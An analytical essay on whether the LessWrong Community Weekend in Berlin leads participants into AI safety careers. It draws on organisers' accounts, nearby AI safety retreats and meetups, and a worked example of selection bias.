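People at the Community Weekend spend three or four days eating, walking and sharing bedrooms. If some of them already work in AI safety, the others can find a way into the field through them. Suppose a physics student from Ghent shares a room at Wannsee with someone who has just finished a training programme for alignment researchers. She learns that the programme exists, when applications close and what the selectors look for. Her roommate introduces her to a friend who needs help with an experiment, and she works on it with him or her by video call through the winter. In spring she applies with a finished project to show. None of this requires a session on AI, but it depends on who shares her room, and she could easily have been with three people who knew no more about AI jobs than she did.

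Luck plays a large part in whether new contacts prove useful. One of the organisers of a 2023 retreat for AI safety workers near Berlin argued that most new contacts make little difference and a few make a large one. Someone who already knows 200 people in the field can therefore still gain a lot from meeting ten more, if one of them is a good collaborator. Events also make it easier to look for such people, because participants can approach strangers without an introduction or a specific reason, and leave if the conversation isn't useful. Linda Linsefors tried to keep some of this when the weekend moved online in 2020. *Online LessWrong Community Weekend* describes her plans for "speed-friending" sessions and a separate platform for casual socialising.

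### The 2015 argument about closeness

At the 2015 weekend, participants could put a "hugs accepted" or "no hugs" sticker on their badges, and many chose the first. A LessWrong user in Vienna who had not been there asked afterwards what the point was. The user expected emotional closeness to hinder the exchange of ideas, because people who like each other recommend things out of good feeling instead of giving evidence. The user suggested that some coldness, with everybody on surname terms, might work better.

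One person replied that people who keep their distance won't talk about their deepest problems, that relationships let participants start projects together, and that it is easier to write to someone after meeting them. Another participant, who had worn a "no hugs" sticker and was perhaps the only one to do so, still thought the objection rested on a false opposition. They said that academics at conferences use first names soon after meeting, and that this doesn't make their arguments worse. A third person, writing for the organisers, added that people listen much more closely to someone they feel is a friend.

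The point about projects is the most relevant to AI safety, though nobody in the thread gave an example of such a project. Closeness probably helps in finding a collaborator, since it helps to know whether a person is reliable and pleasant to work with. The Viennese objection is stronger for deciding whether AI is dangerous, because someone who listens more closely to a friend may also check the friend's argument less carefully.

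### First-hand accounts

The clearest testimony comes from Henry Prowbell, one of the organisers, who announced the 2023 weekend on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Prowbell said he made his first real-life EA friends at the 2018 weekend, found a sense of community there and started taking EA ideas seriously. He "eventually shifted [his] career to focus far more on impact". He also said the weekend introduced him to ideas that changed the course of his life, something the online version of LessWrong had never truly done.

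Prowbell doesn't say what the new work was. In effective altruism, a career with more impact could equally be in AI safety, global health or animal welfare. Katja Grace was due to speak on AI risk in 2018, but he doesn't mention her or AI risk. He also asked readers to come for fun, community and new friends, not for EA career advice.

The organisers of later weekends applied the personal part of this account to participants as a group. In 2024 they wrote that new ideas had "even changed the course of life" for people at the event, and *LessWrong Community Weekend 2026 applications are open* uses the phrase "the course of our life". The wording is so close to Prowbell's that these sentences probably derive from his, so they shouldn't count as further testimony.

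We found no AI safety researcher who publicly credits the weekend with their move into the field, and no founder who credits it with their organisation. Some people who attended or organised weekends have also worked in AI safety, but they give other explanations for how they entered the field. Kaj Sotala, for example, had published on AI risk before the first weekend.

Gunnar Zarncke attended in 2014 and 2015, before his work on AI safety. He is now managing director of aintelope, a project based on the ideas of Steven Byrnes, the researcher whose essay impressed Sotala in 2025. Byrnes had called for research into human social instincts. People are born with drives that somehow lead most of them to care about others, and if researchers understood how, they might be able to build an AI with comparable drives. According to *Brain-like AGI project aintelope*, three people from the Hamburg EA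 community began this research one June. They programmed a simple learning agent in a toy world and collected more than 60 candidate instincts to try out. In August they presented the work at a summer school on AI alignment in Prague, where they found three more people who wanted to collaborate.

In the interview *Humans of AI Safety with Gunnar Zarncke*, Zarncke said his interest in alignment grew gradually, much like observing how children behave and think. He knew about the problem for some time without knowing what to do about it, until an opportunity came through "a lucky coincidence". He began with about ten hours a week after his regular job, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism, later paid for some of the work. He didn't mention the Berlin weekend in the interview.

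The weekend may have led to the project indirectly. After the 2015 event, Zarncke wrote that he had committed there to organising another LessWrong meetup in Hamburg. The project's first members came from that city, though seven or more years later, and they may not have come from his circle. He has not made this connection himself, and a LessWrong meetup is not the same as an EA group. He does believe in meeting in person. His team works remotely, and he said that when its members got together for a weekend, there was so much energy that it felt like a conference of their own.

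Linsefors was already established in AI safety when she helped keep the weekend going by running it online in 2020. In November 2017 she went to a large EA conference in London to find other AI safety researchers to work alongside. Conversations in the corridors there left her with a vague plan for a research retreat. Someone who overheard her describing the idea joined in, and she met a third organiser while staying at an acquaintance's home. The retreat became the first AI Safety Camp, held in Gran Canaria in April 2018, where five teams spent ten days on problems in AI alignment. At least two participants changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence in doing research. She names the conference, conversations and people that led to the camp, but similar detail is missing for the Community Weekend. It is unknown whether she had been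 to a weekend before 2018.

An organiser of LessOnline, a rationalist gathering in California that also lets participants fill much of the schedule, had attended two of the early Berlin weekends. In 2024, a commenter wondered whether Berlin had been a big inspiration for LessOnline. The organiser said it had not, at least for his part in the event, and named two private events in 2021 and 2022 as larger influences.

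### AI safety events in and near Berlin

At the end of the 2015 weekend, people talked about Berlin becoming a hub for rationalists and effective altruists, and one participant wrote afterwards that this would be great. The user from Vienna thought the city's freelancers and start-ups would suit such a community. Someone else agreed that many young people want to live in Berlin, and that few financial firms there compete with technology companies for the clever ones. But Munich and Hamburg also have technology industries, so Berlin stands out much less in Germany than Silicon Valley does in the United States.

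People who go home from Wannsee wanting to do more about AI need others nearby to talk to between the yearly weekends, and a hub would help with that. A participant at LessOnline in 2024 wrote that spending time among LessWrong people always made them want to do something more direct about AI. But they ran server software for a living, a skill the field didn't seem to lack, and would not move to the San Francisco area for a job there.

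*Berlin AI Alignment Open Meetup September 2022* (pranomostro, 2022) describes a group of about three people in Berlin who were trying to do independent alignment research in some of their free time. They held an open evening at a food garden just after that year's EAGx Berlin and invited anyone who was doubtful about coming to "just show up". Five people signed up, one of whom warned that work might get in the way.

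The 2023 retreat was much larger. Carolin Basilowski, who later led the EAGx Berlin team, and Magdalena Wache, an independent alignment researcher, organised it from 30 March to 2 April at a house about two hours from Berlin's airport. They invited people based in Europe who worked on AI safety or intended to, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund covered the costs, so participants paid nothing. (An update on the announcement is dated April 2022, but the update links to a review of the retreat, so the year is evidently a mistake. No separate retreat in 2022 has turned up.) Sixty-seven people came, about half of them students, and filled an empty schedule with their own sessions, as people do at Wannsee.

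On the last day, nine of them said they wanted to start a project as a result. Wache would have guessed that about five would keep going after the initial enthusiasm faded. In a survey four months later, more than nine reported having started one. Others had found research collaborators, changed careers or got into SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Wache left out people who said they would have done the same without the retreat. The survey had a single free-text question, and she sorted the answers into her own categories, which she called pretty subjective. Even so, the survey is far better evidence about careers than anything available for the Community Weekend.

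One commenter worried that an unconference with no quality control could steer beginners towards poor research. An organiser replied that one of the sessions they had learned most from was by a non-expert with no polished presentation. It worked, they said, because the group was small enough for lots of questions. The organisers also encouraged people to leave any session that wasn't the best use of their time. *What I learned at the AI Safety Europe Retreat*, by a participant, recommends that beginners who can't yet do technical research help by organising events for more experienced people or by "distillation", which means rewriting difficult research so that newcomers can follow it.

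By 2025 a network called AI Safety Berlin was holding open evenings. *Berlin AI Safety Meetup* (GuyP, 2025) announced one for July, with a talk on protecting future AI models from theft by the most capable attackers, followed by ten minutes for anyone to pitch a project. The network also rents desks. At AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Machwerk*, which 22 people attended, visitors could work for free all day, pay about €10 for lunch, and get feedback on their career plans. The hosts offered to introduce newcomers to other members. SAIGE (2026), an event calendar, lists a Berlin talk on 28 April by Tilman Räuker, co-director of the fellowship organiser Pivotal Research, on what AI safety organisations look for and how to move into such jobs.

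Someone who already wants to work on AI safety will get more practical help from these events than from the weekend, which happens only once a year. She can ask about a job application at one coworking day and bring the next draft to another. The weekend is better suited to someone who hasn't decided whether AI is worth worrying about, or hasn't thought about it. Few such people would spend a Thursday evening at a talk on model security, but they might come to Wannsee for the company and meet someone at breakfast who goes to those talks.

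The hope of 2015 has partly come true, at least for AI safety. An organiser writing in AI Safety Berlin's *AI Governance Berlin* counted at least ten AI governance professionals in the city and more than 30 others with relevant policy expertise, many of whom probably didn't know of each other. The Foresight Institute, a US non-profit, planned a Berlin centre for 2026 with its own computers and support for projects in AI safety and science. AI Safety Berlin's *Getting European AI Right*, an evening about Europe's future with AI, drew 206 people, nearly as many as the Community Weekend's organisers expect at their event. Nobody has shown that the weekend helped bring this about, and Berlin, with its universities and national government, might have attracted such groups anyway.

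### The clash with EAGx Berlin in 2024

The weekend and EAGx, the EA conference, usually complement each other. In 2023, for example, the organisers expected EAGx to take place a few weeks before the weekend and bring interesting people to the city. EAGx also has AI sessions that newcomers can easily join. One was a role-play of how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. About 70 people tried it in two sessions, and EA Berlin's *AI Risk Scenario Roleplay* later offered it again to anyone interested.

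The weekend and EAGx clashed in September 2024, and the organisers at Wannsee called having to pick one community over the other "an unkind choice". They offered conference-goers a €150 bed-and-breakfast ticket, so someone looking for work in AI safety could talk to employers at EAGx during the day and to rationalists at the hostel at night. Applications for the weekend opened in May, but EAGx didn't decide on its applications until July, so anyone who waited for its answer risked finding the hostel full. The organisers therefore told people to apply to both, pay for a regular ticket once the weekend had accepted them, and claim back the difference if EAGx accepted them too.

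### Would they have gone into AI safety anyway?

People who already worry about AI are more likely to read LessWrong closely, hear of the weekend and apply, and the organisers have favoured applicants with related interests. So even if many former participants now work in AI safety, that would not show that the weekend led them to it.

This selection effect can be large. Imagine 1,000 European readers of LessWrong, of whom 200 are seriously worried about AI. Suppose 20% of the worried readers and 1% of the rest will take up AI safety work within five years, whether or not they attend the Community Weekend in Berlin. If 30% of the worried readers and 5% of the others attend, there are 100 participants, 60 of them worried. About 12 of these 100 will later work in AI safety, compared with about 36 (4%) of the 900 who did not attend. Participants are about three times as likely to enter the field,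 even though the weekend has no effect in this example.

Prowbell's account is better evidence than such a comparison, because he describes what changed and contrasts it with years of reading online. But he can't know what he would have done otherwise. He might have met similar people at an EA conference in 2019, in which case the weekend brought his career change forward by a year. He was also writing to attract applicants, and people for whom the weekend led to nothing have little reason to post about it. Wache, however, suspected that surveys miss the vaguer benefits of a gathering, such as feeling part of a community, because concrete results are easier to remember.

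A fairer test would compare people who got a place with similar people who didn't. With 250 places and one and a half applications for each, the organisers turn away about 125 people. If they chose participants at random, and 5% of those turned away later went into AI safety, that would be about six people. Among the 250 participants, there would be 12 or 13 if the weekend had no effect and 25 if it doubled their chances. A difference that large could still be due to chance, so confirming it would take several years of data. However, the organisers choose people partly by attitude and interests, and anyone they turn away can apply again the next year.

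They could more easily copy Wache by writing to participants four months later to ask what they had done because of the weekend and what they would have done anyway. The only survey they have published, from 2015, was about what people had liked.
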